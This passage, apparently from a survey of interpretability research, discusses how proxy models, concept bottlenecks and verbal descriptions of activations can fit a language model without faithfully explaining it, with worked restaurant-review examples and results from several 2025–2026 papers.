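Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the squared error was already about 40%. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger sets of features improved fidelity, reproducing the next word more often, but made this aspect of faithfulness worse. They were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the effects and much worse at predicting their size.

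A more readable proxy can have a different causal structure from the original model. When a version with separate features for each layer was applied to a question about capitals, its features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another over several layers. The cross-layer version compressed this into a much shorter path, which is easier to follow but wrong if the original model does use this repeated reinforcement. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to one word and not another, and Ameisen and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed in their tests.

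*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that matching outputs is only a behavioural criterion, and compares a replacement model to an animal that biologists study in place of another species. This criticism is fair for any untested path, but weaker for the sum of 36 and 59, where the researchers changed the features and observed the result in Haiku itself.

### Matching states or matching outputs

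Replacement models learn to reproduce a model's internal states, on the assumption that similar states lead to similar behaviour. Im, Oldfield and colleagues tested this assumption in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (October 2026).

Two models read stories about moral conflicts and judged whether the author of each story was in the wrong. A second version of each prompt added that the user thought the author was in the wrong. This suggestion lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B-it. A keyword search found that the models acknowledged the suggestion in only 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses and 4 of 500 Gemma responses.

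Im and colleagues measured the suggestion's influence by holding a response fixed and comparing the probabilities the model gave each next word under the two prompts. They then trained a small network to edit the internal state halfway through the model, so that a run on one prompt would behave like a run on the other. One version was trained to reproduce the other run's internal states, and another to reproduce its next-word probabilities. They scored each version by the share of the original difference in probabilities that its edits removed.

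For DeepSeek, matching outputs removed 47.8% of the difference, while matching states removed 20.4%. For Gemma, matching states could make the difference larger than with no edit. In both models, edits that matched states came closer to the other run's states than edits that matched outputs did, but reproduced its behaviour less closely.

An edit to a model's internal state can remove most of the squared error without correcting the output. Suppose a state consists of two numbers and should change from (10, 1) to (14, 2), but later layers use only the second number. An edit to (14, 1) removes 94% of the squared error but doesn't affect the output, whereas an edit to (10, 2) removes only 6% and gives exactly the right output.

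The comparison somewhat favours output matching, because that version learned to improve the score itself and could edit more of the prompt. But with output matching, an edit can produce the right words through a computation that the model never uses, just as the two addition proxies reach the same sum in different ways.

Im and colleagues therefore used the edits only to suggest where to look. The most important edits were often at the words of the question and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation. Copying the model's own states at these places from one run to the other removed 16.2% of the difference for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, several times as much as copying states at random places. Most of the suggestion's influence must therefore work in other ways. The study covers only this kind of suggestion.

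### Describing internal states in words

Some recent methods describe a model's internal states in ordinary language instead of lists of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state and another to rebuild the state from the description. The rebuilt states captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the original states.

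In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". Before Claude began the second line, the description of its internal state already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and the related words to match. They then rebuilt the state from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to Claude's actual state. About half the time, this changed the ending as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house", so the description had captured something Claude used.

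The descriptions also contain many false details. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims were more often true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The results of Im and colleagues are a reason for caution, because these networks learn by rebuilding states. Another is that such descriptions failed to improve predictions in Karvonen and colleagues' tests.

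*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, a method for describing a model's internal state in short phrases. Older methods translate a state into single words or parts of words, so they might show "black" when the model represents a black hole. Concept Lens has the model propose phrases that begin with such a word, then measures how closely the model's representation of each phrase matches the original state.

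Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 prompts that hint at a concept without naming it. Averaged over five models, the right concept was among the top ten for 36.6% or 54.5% of the prompts, depending on which older method supplied the first word. An earlier method with a fixed list of phrases reached 21.7%. When they added the right concept to the candidates themselves, the figure rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, so most failures occurred because the model hadn't proposed that concept.

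Swapping the representation of one concept for another changed the models' answers in the expected direction, which shows that these concepts can influence the output. But a concept can be present without influencing the output. In one example, a model read two puzzles about people's ages, one of which contradicted itself, and answered both times that Noor was the youngest. For the faulty puzzle, Concept Lens found the phrase "contradiction between the statements" in the model's state, although the answer did not reflect it.

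## What a list of readable concepts leaves out

A person can take in a list of ten or twenty concepts, but a target model's output nearly always depends on something a list that short omits. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) accepts that no fixed set of labelled concepts can capture everything in a text. Longer lists capture more, but they are harder to read and much harder to test.

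### Completeness

Completeness is how much of the target model's output the concept values can recover if the proxy combines them in the best possible way. One measure is the share of the variance in the output that the best h explains:

completeness = Var(E[M | concepts]) / Var(M)

Here E[M | concepts] is the target model's average output over all texts with the same concept values. The service-only proxy had a completeness of 64% even though service had no effect on the rating, so high completeness doesn't show that the concepts affect the model's output.

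Suppose a target model starts each rating at 3 stars and moves it up or down by a fixed amount for each of five independent yes-or-no concepts: 0.7 stars for food, 0.5 for service, 0.3 for ambiance, and 0.2 each for noise and spelling. Each of 900 turns of phrase also moves the rating up or down by 0.01 stars. If every concept and phrase is present half the time, the total variance is 1, and the phrases account for 9% of it.

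| Concepts on the list | Completeness | Combinations of values |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 49% | 2 |
| Food and service | 74% | 4 |
| Food, service and ambiance | 83% | 8 |
| Food, service, ambiance and noise | 87% | 16 |
| All five concepts | 91% | 32 |
| All five concepts and 450 phrases | 95.5% | about 10¹³⁷ |

The first two concepts recover three quarters of the variance. After the fifth, another 450 entries add 4.5 percentage points and make the list too long for anyone to read.

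The missing 9% could also come from a single rare concept. If the model takes off three stars whenever a review mentions food poisoning, and 1% of reviews do, that concept accounts for about as much variance as the 900 phrases together. A proxy without it is almost exactly right about most reviews and wrong by about three stars on the rest. The completeness figure is about the same in both cases, but an analyst can often tell them apart by reading the reviews on which the proxy is furthest off.

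### Too many combinations to test

A set of n concepts with k values each has kⁿ possible combinations. CEBaB has four concepts with three values each, which makes 81 combinations. Ten three-valued concepts would make 59,049, and twenty would make about 3.5 billion. Starting from one review, an analyst can change a single concept in n(k − 1) ways, which is 40 for twenty three-valued concepts, but can change one or more concepts in kⁿ − 1 ways.

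Researchers avoid most of this work by assuming a simple form for h. An additive proxy with twenty three-valued concepts needs only 41 numbers, one for the starting value and 40 for the possible changes. Letting every pair of concepts interact adds

n(n − 1)/2 × (k − 1)² = 190 × 4 = 760

more numbers, which is still manageable. But pairs may not be enough either. If a target model takes off two stars only when food, service and ambiance are all bad, an analyst who changes at most two concepts in a review that praises all three will find no effect.

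Testing a random sample of combinations gives a fair estimate of the average error but is a poor way to find rare errors. Each combination needs several texts, because a change such as "bad service" is ambiguous. If each question needs its own graph, the tests must also be repeated for each one.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept's value carries information outside the concept's stated meaning, which makes a list of concepts look more complete than it is. Graded scores make leakage easy. For example, the target model that rates only the food could be paired with a proxy whose only concept is service, which g scores between 0 and 1.

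| Food | Service | Service score | Target model's stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 0.9 | 4 |
| Bad | Good | 0.8 | 2 |
| Good | Bad | 0.2 | 4 |
| Bad | Bad | 0.1 | 2 |

Rounding the service score always gives the correct label, so g looks perfect. But the exact score also encodes information about the food, so a flexible h can learn to map 0.9 and 0.2 to 4 stars, and 0.8 and 0.1 to 2 stars. The proxy then reproduces every rating through a concept that the target model ignores.

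This can happen whenever g and h are trained together, because any information that helps predict the output lowers the imitation loss, whatever the concept is called. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. An analyst could calculate exactly how much this concept contributes to an output and still be wrong about what the concept encodes.

Some tests on rewritten texts fail to detect the problem. For example, a review complains about both food and service, and someone rewrites it to make the waiter polite. When the proxy reads the new text, g gives a score of 0.8 and the proxy correctly predicts 2 stars. The error appears only when the analyst changes the score by hand from 0.1 to 0.9, which raises the predicted rating by two stars although the true effect of service is zero.

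One remedy is to round the scores before h uses them. Another is to train h on the true concept labels instead of g's scores, so that h never learns to use the hidden differences. Koh and colleagues did this in one version of their concept bottleneck models. In the example, if food and service agree in 90% of reviews, either remedy reduces the proxy's completeness from 100% to the 64% that the service labels alone provide.

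Madsen and colleagues tested a partial version of the second remedy on a language model. Early in training, the model used the labelled concepts to predict words, then gradually switched to its own concept predictions. In trials with a small model, letting the share of labelled concepts fall below half made the concepts match their names less closely and didn't improve the model's abilities. This suggests that the labels help the concepts keep their meanings.

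The evidence is indirect, though, because the match score depends only on which words a concept makes more likely. A "sports" concept could favour words about sport and still be slightly more active in texts about men. In a later stage of training the full-size model, Madsen and colleagues phased out the labels, since they aren't available when people use the model. A language model's average rating of the match barely changed, from 3.73 to 3.77 out of 5, but that doesn't rule out this kind of leakage.

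### Rewriting part of a model in words

If verbal descriptions captured everything that matters about a model's features, the model would still work with those descriptions in place of part of it. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model.

They first trained a transcoder to imitate the MLP in the model's sixth layer. At each word, its encoder activates only the 32 strongest of 32,768 features, and its decoder turns these into the MLP's output. A language model then wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, based on texts in which the feature was active.

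Paulo and Belrose then replaced the encoder with these descriptions. They gave Llama 3 8B each feature's description and a text, and it predicted how active the feature should be at the last word, on a scale from 0 to 10. It greatly overestimated the activity, so they rescaled its predictions to match how often and how strongly each feature is normally active. They again kept the 32 highest values and passed them to the original decoder. The descriptions therefore replaced only the step that computes feature activity, and only in one layer.

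They measured the damage by the model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts the next word less well, and compared it with Pythia's loss at earlier stages of training. The transcoder alone, without any descriptions, raised the loss to its level after 25% of training. With all the features read from descriptions, the loss rose to its level after 10% to 15% of training. Removing the MLP's output altogether did about the same damage.

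Replacing only some of the features didn't help much. When Paulo and Belrose replaced the best-described features first, the result was only slightly better than switching off the same share of features, and when they chose features at random, it was worse. A second experiment, with a sparse autoencoder in the same layer, gave similar results.

The main problem was that the descriptions were too general. When a feature was inactive, Llama correctly predicted this only about 80% of the time. With 32,768 features, that means more than 6,500 false alarms at every word, compared with 32 active features. Even 99% accuracy would leave over 300 false alarms, and accuracy would have to reach about 99.9% for there to be as few false alarms as active features. Rescaling removed many false alarms but also switched off features that should have been active.

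A description can seem accurate to a person but be useless as a replacement for the feature it describes. "Words about food" may fit every text that activates a feature, but it also fits thousands of texts that don't.

The task may still be possible. When Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions using the exact distribution the predictions should have had, the rewritten model did better than one without the MLP's output. They expected more calibration data to give a similar improvement, but 10,000 texts already required 327 million predictions. Llama 3 8B is weak by current standards, and a stronger model with longer descriptions would probably make fewer mistakes. But it would still have to read tens of thousands of descriptions to replace one layer of a very small model.

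### Training a language model to use named concepts

Guide Labs, which builds interpretable models, argues that researchers should train models to use readable concepts from the start instead of trying to recover concepts from finished models. It applies the idea of concept bottleneck models to language models, which choose among many thousands of possible words rather than a few labels.

Its model Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has 8 billion weights. To train it, Madsen and colleagues built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from tags extracted from millions of documents. They then labelled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with these concepts. In a blind test on a sample of concepts, people rated how well each name fitted the words typical of its concept. The library's names scored 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people scored 3.50.

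Most of Steerling works like other language models. Just before it chooses a word, however, a concept module splits its internal state into three parts:

state = K + U + R

K is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, and U is a similar sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model learns without labels. R, the residual, is whatever K and U don't capture. The final step is linear, so each possible word's score is the sum of contributions from the three parts. An analyst can break down the contributions from K and U by individual concept.

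The sum is exact because R makes up for whatever K and U miss, like the corrections in a local replacement model, so its exactness isn't evidence for the concepts. The size of R matters instead, because it shows how much K and U miss.

As first described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), the design had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through K and U. Madsen and colleagues later compared small models trained with and without a residual, and kept it. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, levelled off at about 31% without the residual and 36% with it, compared with 25% for guessing.

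To measure how much they rely on it, they calculate the share of the concept module in each word's score:

share = (|K's contribution| + |U's contribution|) / (|K's| + |U's| + |R's contribution|)

The average share was 85.1% after the main training, 87.6% after a second stage and 89.3% after training to follow instructions. The remaining 10.7% passes through unnamed components. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) also reports that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The small models did worse, but they had no residual at any point in training, so the two results are compatible.

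The formula ignores signs, so it can make the residual look less important than it is. If K contributes +5, U −4 and R +1, the share is 90%, but the word's score is 2, and half of that comes from the residual.

More importantly, the 89.3% combines named and unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output people could describe in advance. The unlabelled concepts get names only afterwards, from the words they make more likely. Some are easy to recognise. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists one for British spelling and one for the word "you" in six languages. But most unlabelled concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a measure of coherence, while most named ones scored between 0.35 and 0.45.

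Named and unlabelled concepts can also encode the same information, which makes their separate contributions misleading. Madsen and colleagues penalised this overlap during training. Their measure of it fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the second stage but rose to 2.86 after the model was trained to follow instructions.

Guide Labs' strongest evidence is that readability didn't get worse with scale, contrary to what many researchers had expected. Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes, with computing power varying by a factor of about 1,000. Models trained with more computing power detected the concepts more accurately, separated named from unlabelled concepts better and sent a larger share of their output through the concept module. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that model size mainly improved detection and separation, while more training data brought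 the concepts closer to their names. However, the trend from small models predicted that 91.5% of Steerling's output would go through the concept module, somewhat above the actual 87.6%.

The loss in ability is harder to judge. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. Steerling did well for the computing power used to train it, but four of the six models were clearly better.

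Even a residual of zero would not make the whole model readable. The concept module shows which concepts favour a word at the last step, but not how the earlier layers computed those concepts. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the entire model understandable. In the terms used for proxies, Steerling has a readable h with a very long list of inputs, and its g is a language model with billions of weights.

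### Questions that the data cannot answer

Adding concepts can also make it harder to answer questions about changing them. In *From Black-box to Causal-box*, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) study questions such as "what would this model have predicted if the person in the photograph had smiled?" A smile also raises the cheekbones, so a correct answer has to include that change. They call a type of model causally interpretable for a question if any two models of that type must give the same answer whenever they agree on all the data.

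A restaurant example shows how this can fail. A model predicts 4 stars if the ambiance is pleasant and 2 if it isn't. The ambiance is pleasant on 80% of quiet evenings and 30% of noisy ones, and no hidden cause affects both noise and ambiance. One diner had a noisy, unpleasant evening. What would the model have predicted for this diner if the evening had been quiet?

Suppose that quiet never spoils an evening that would have been pleasant with noise. Then 30% of evenings are pleasant either way, 50% are pleasant only in a quiet room and 20% are always unpleasant. Among evenings that are unpleasant with noise, quiet would have helped in 50 out of 70 cases, or 71%. But we would see the same data if 70% of evenings were pleasant only in a quiet room, 20% only in a noisy one and 10% in both. In that case, quiet would certainly have helped this diner. We can't tell which case is true from unaltered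 reviews, however many we collect.

Hwang and colleagues prove a simple criterion for when the problem is absent. Let T be the concepts that the model uses and W the concepts that the question changes. The data determine the answer exactly when

T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W)

where ND(W) contains the concepts that no concept in W affects, directly or indirectly. A model that uses food, service and noise can therefore answer the question about noise. Once it also uses ambiance, it can't, because noise affects ambiance. It can still answer a question that sets both noise and ambiance, because ambiance then belongs to W.

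When the criterion holds, the analyst can read the concept values from the input, replace the ones in question and recompute the output. To apply the criterion, the analyst needs to know only which other concepts the changed ones affect, not the whole causal graph.

The criterion implies a trade-off with accuracy. Giving a model more concepts can reduce the set of questions it can answer but never expand it. Any set of questions has a single largest list of permitted concepts, and adding questions can only shrink that list. The model loses accuracy if a forbidden concept carries information that the permitted ones lack.

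Hwang and colleagues showed this with images of coloured digits, some with a bar at the top whose presence depended on the digit. The most accurate of four models used digit, colour and bar, but estimates of how its output would change with a different digit were far off. A model without the bar was less accurate but gave correct estimates. All four models gave correct estimates for changes of colour, which affected neither the digit nor the bar.

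They also trained models to predict whether people would find a face attractive. A model that used only smiling and gender consistently predicted that a smile would make a face more attractive. Versions that also used high cheekbones or an open mouth, both of which smiling affects, often predicted no improvement. Nobody knows the true effect of a smile in these photographs, so this test shows only that the estimates differ.

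*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) reports that arranging a model's concepts according to real-world causes improved its response to interventions without reducing its accuracy. This is consistent with the trade-off, which concerns what the data alone can determine. A causal model of the world adds assumptions that, if correct, can help answer further questions.

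A black-box language model fails the criterion for every concept, because it reads the text and every concept affects the text. The theorem covers only unaltered data, so this is less of an obstacle for an analyst who can rewrite reviews and run the model on them. But it is a risk for anyone who builds a proxy from unaltered data. Removing ambiance from the proxy would give a definite answer to the question about noise, but if the target model responds to ambiance, that answer may be true only of the proxy.

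## Why different proxies can fit the same model equally well

Suppose an analyst tests two proxies for a model that rates restaurant reviews. One uses only whether the food was good, and the other uses only whether the diner plans to return. Each predicts four stars for yes and two for no. Every rewrite in the test set changes both features, because an editor who changes the food from good to bad also tends to remove the promise to return.

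| Text | In the test set | Food proxy | Return proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lobster was superb. We'll be back. | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| The lobster was terrible. Never again. | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| The lobster was terrible, but we'll be back. | No | 2 | 4 |

If the target model gives the first text four stars and the second two, both proxies match it on every tested text and rewrite. But they disagree by two stars on the third text. A single run of the target model on that text could show which proxy is right, whereas a thousand more reviews like the first two would not.

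Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to explanations. In its framework of questions, admissible explanations and an error measure, the explanation is identifiable if exactly one admissible candidate has the lowest expected error, apart from differences researchers have agreed to ignore. The food and return proxies tie at zero error, so the test set doesn't identify the explanation. If the test set included the third text, at most one of them could still have zero error. Identifiability therefore depends on the questions and the admissible candidates as well as the target model.

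### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often lump together as fragility:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on which texts happened to be in the sample or on random choices during training. A proxy fitted to 50 reviews may give service a large weight that disappears with another 50.
- **Misspecification:** even the best admissible proxy fits badly, for example when an additive proxy imitates a model that lowers its rating only if there are two complaints.
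- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible proxies fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** a researcher measures one thing and draws a conclusion about another, for example by treating every concept that a probe can read as one that the model uses.

More data of the same kind reduces only estimation error. Misspecification is easy to notice because the error stays high whatever the analyst does, but non-identifiability is harder because the chosen proxy fits well.

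The paper calls non-identifiability the common root of the field's failures, but its own opening example has other causes. It compares the internal states of a BERT model with random weights to the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews, and finds many correlations that pass the usual significance threshold. The paper attributes these to a failure to correct for running many tests, which is a form of estimation error, and to a mismatch between measurement and claim.

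### Too little evidence or too many mechanisms

Non-identifiability has two sources. One is underspecification, where there isn't enough evidence to distinguish the candidate proxies, as with the food and return proxies. The other is overdetermination, where the model contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the output.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates overdetermination with a tiny network. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. To find which part of the network produces the output, a researcher keeps some nodes and fixes the others at 0. The table compares the network's output with the predictions of three candidate explanations.

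| Test | Network | Only A matters | Only B matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three candidates pass the first two tests. Choosing the simplest one doesn't help, because "only A" and "only B" are equally simple and the network treats A and B alike. Setting each node separately rules out every explanation except the correct one.

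The paper recommends that researchers address underspecification by narrowing the set of admissible explanations, for example by limiting their complexity. For overdetermination, it recommends more varied interventions.

The first remedy can produce a unique but wrong answer. If the analyst removes "plans to come back" from the list of concepts, they will select the food proxy even if the target model responds only to the promise to return. In the lobster example, a new rewrite that changes only the food would be better evidence than any rule for choosing between the two proxies.

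The second remedy is harder to apply to real language models, because nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the mechanisms. When researchers disable one component of a language model, others can compensate, so a component that normally produces the behavior can appear unimportant.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common such ties are in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. One way is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. These methods use different intermediate concepts but always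 give the same output.

In the first of two searches for explanations, the researchers looked for every part of the network that still computed XOR with the rest removed, then listed the logical operations that each neuron in that part could represent. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

In the second, the researchers started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each match with interchange interventions, which copy internal states from one run into another. Both algorithms passed every swap, with 159 different placements between them. A researcher who had tested only one algorithm would have seen a perfect score and had no reason to test another.

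Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks on logical operations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match under the second.

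The totals somewhat overstate the problem for someone who wants a readable proxy, because they count the same algorithm in two groups of neurons as two explanations, even though both describe the same intermediate concepts. The first method also checks interpretations only against the network's normal activity, not against interventions. But the search left out many of the larger parts of each network, and the first method would have found even more explanations in a full search.

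It is unclear how these results carry over to language models. Networks trained on several operations at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four operations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model performs a huge number of tasks, which might reduce the number of equally good explanations, but it is also far larger, which might increase it. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 parts of the last few layers that could each do those layers' job alone.

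A unique explanation may not always be necessary. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Similarly, two proxies that agree on every text anyone will submit would be equally useful for predicting ratings. But a chef who wants better ratings needs to know whether to improve the lobster or ask diners to mention their next visit, and the food and return proxies give different advice.

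### When any algorithm fits any network

The networks in that study had few neurons, and the researchers searched among fairly simple mappings between a network's states and an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different internal states, that every layer has at least one state leading to any given output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

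These assumptions allow the mapping to work like a lookup table, and every swap succeeds only because the mapping contains the right answers. Each internal state reveals the exact input, so the mapping can identify which inputs were used in a swap. It can then turn the result into a state that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts.

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but in experiments Sutter and colleagues found that flexible mappings can succeed even on networks that don't. They used the small Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The candidate algorithm first determines the order of the names, then uses it to choose the answer.

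With a flexible mapping, the results of swaps matched this algorithm's predictions 100% of the time in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-weight model, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A perfect score for the fully trained model is therefore not evidence that it uses the algorithm.

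Such a mapping can be hard to find in practice. In another task, a network was given two pairs of items and had to answer yes if the items matched in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm that begins by copying the first item reached only about 50% accuracy with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible mapping was too simple for this algorithm.

### Which restrictions make a match informative

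Distributed alignment search, for example, allows only rotations of the internal state, so the theorem no longer applies. For the larger Pythia model, the accuracy of such mappings rose roughly as the model's ability improved, and came close to 100% only at the end of training. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy at the task, so even these simple mappings may have learned some of the task themselves.

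The restriction also assumes that models store concepts along straight directions in their internal states. If a search with rotations fails, the model may not use the algorithm, or it may store its variables in a more complicated form. Allowing more complicated mappings could find those variables but could also match an algorithm that the model doesn't use. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and Sutter and colleagues offer no general way to balance the two risks.

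Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), who defend causal abstraction, accept the theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They compare it to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system runs almost any program. They would say that a network implements an algorithm even if the mapping between them is very complicated, because the mapping still shows how to control the network. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation.

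A good explanation, in their view, should also predict what a system will do in untested cases. They describe a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If the child checks each pair for a match and then compares the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. A mapping that only encodes the answers for shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. They also cite research on language models in which variables found with simple mappings helped predict answers to new versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

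An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. The flexible mapping they fitted on one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with other names. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose a lookup table without assuming that concepts lie along straight directions. It doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, though, because two different mappings may work on the new inputs. Geiger and colleagues also expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

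### Concepts with the wrong names

A proxy can also have the right structure but the wrong labels. Suppose F is 1 if the food is good and 0 if it is bad, and a proxy computes

stars = 2 + 2F

Replacing F with its opposite, F′ = 1 − F, gives

stars = 4 − 2F′

Both formulas always give the same rating. If someone mistakenly labels F′ "good food", the second formula appears to show that good food lowers a restaurant's rating by two stars. An analyst can also swap the labels "food" and "service" without changing any output, because the calculation doesn't use the labels. The risk of mislabeling is greatest for concepts that a network learns without human labels.

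*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that being able to predict a model's outputs is necessary but not sufficient for understanding it. An earlier paper, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), proposes that translating one label into another is sound if both apply to the same objects. Translating "red" into the Latin "rubrum" passes this test, but translating it into "unum" ("one") fails.

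An analyst can check a proxy's labels by comparing each concept's values with people's judgements of the same texts. This catches inverted and swapped labels, but the result depends on which texts are used. In the lobster test set, "good food" and "plans to come back" apply to exactly the same reviews, so either label would pass.

Only some ways of re-encoding concepts preserve what an intervention means. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study models that store each concept in a separate block of numbers. They prove that re-encoding the numbers within each block and moving them to new positions preserves causal meaning, as long as one keeps track of which numbers belong to which concept. Any other re-encoding breaks at least one possible causal abstraction, though it may leave a particular one intact.

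Their example of a harmful re-encoding also applies to reviews. Instead of recording food and service, a proxy could record service and whether food and service differ in quality. The two versions contain the same information, since bad service plus "they differ" implies good food. But to make the food bad, an analyst now has to set "they differ" according to the service, to yes if the service is good and to no if it is bad. An analyst who always sets it to yes will make the food good in every review with bad service.

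Wrong concepts can also combine with a wrong rule to give correct outputs. In an example from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a network has to judge whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, but never even-odd. A network could count odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct answers for the training pairs (0, 0 and 1), but −1 for even-odd, where the correct answer is 1.

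Human labels for the concepts reduce this problem but don't remove it. In the subtraction example, the network classifies both digits correctly and still learns the wrong rule. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the data determine both the concepts and the rule. In the paper's experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several countermeasures combined.

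### What each safeguard rules out

Comparison with a randomised network tests whether an explanation depends on anything the model has learned. The researcher applies the same method to copies of the network with random weights and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If a trained network beats each of 20 random copies, p is 1/21, just under 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random copies at any layer.

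The result was different for a Pythia model probed for the locations of places. A probe could predict latitude and longitude fairly well from the model's initial representations of the words in a place name. But probes on the trained model's later layers did clearly better than probes on random layers applied to the same word representations. The comparison therefore separates what the network computes from what its input already contains.

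A random baseline would also have shown that the perfect matches Sutter and colleagues found were uninformative, since random networks scored just as well. It can't be used to choose between two explanations that both beat it, as the food and return proxies probably would. It also requires access to the model's weights. Customers of a closed model can instead shuffle its outputs among the texts and refit the proxy, but this rules out only a fit that arises by chance.

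An analyst can rule out lookup tables by restricting the mapping, but may then miss concepts that the model stores in an unexpected form. Testing a mapping on new kinds of input catches many lookup tables without that risk, but the analyst has to decide which new inputs matter.

Testing more varied interventions rules out any proxy that predicts a new result wrongly. As long as at least one proxy predicts every result exactly, adding interventions cannot increase the number of proxies tied for the best fit. The most useful new text is one on which the remaining proxies disagree. An analyst can find such texts by running the proxies on many possible rewrites before querying the target model. This only distinguishes between proxies that somebody has thought of, so another explanation could fit the results equally well.

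Reporting uncertainty stops researchers from presenting one of several explanations as the only one, though it doesn't eliminate any of them. An ordinary confidence interval isn't enough, because it covers only estimation error. In the lobster example, with thousands of reviews, the interval for the effect of food could be extremely narrow around two stars even if the true effect is zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit. Here, the analyst would report that the rating falls by two stars when both the food and the plan to return change, and that the tests can't show which is responsible.
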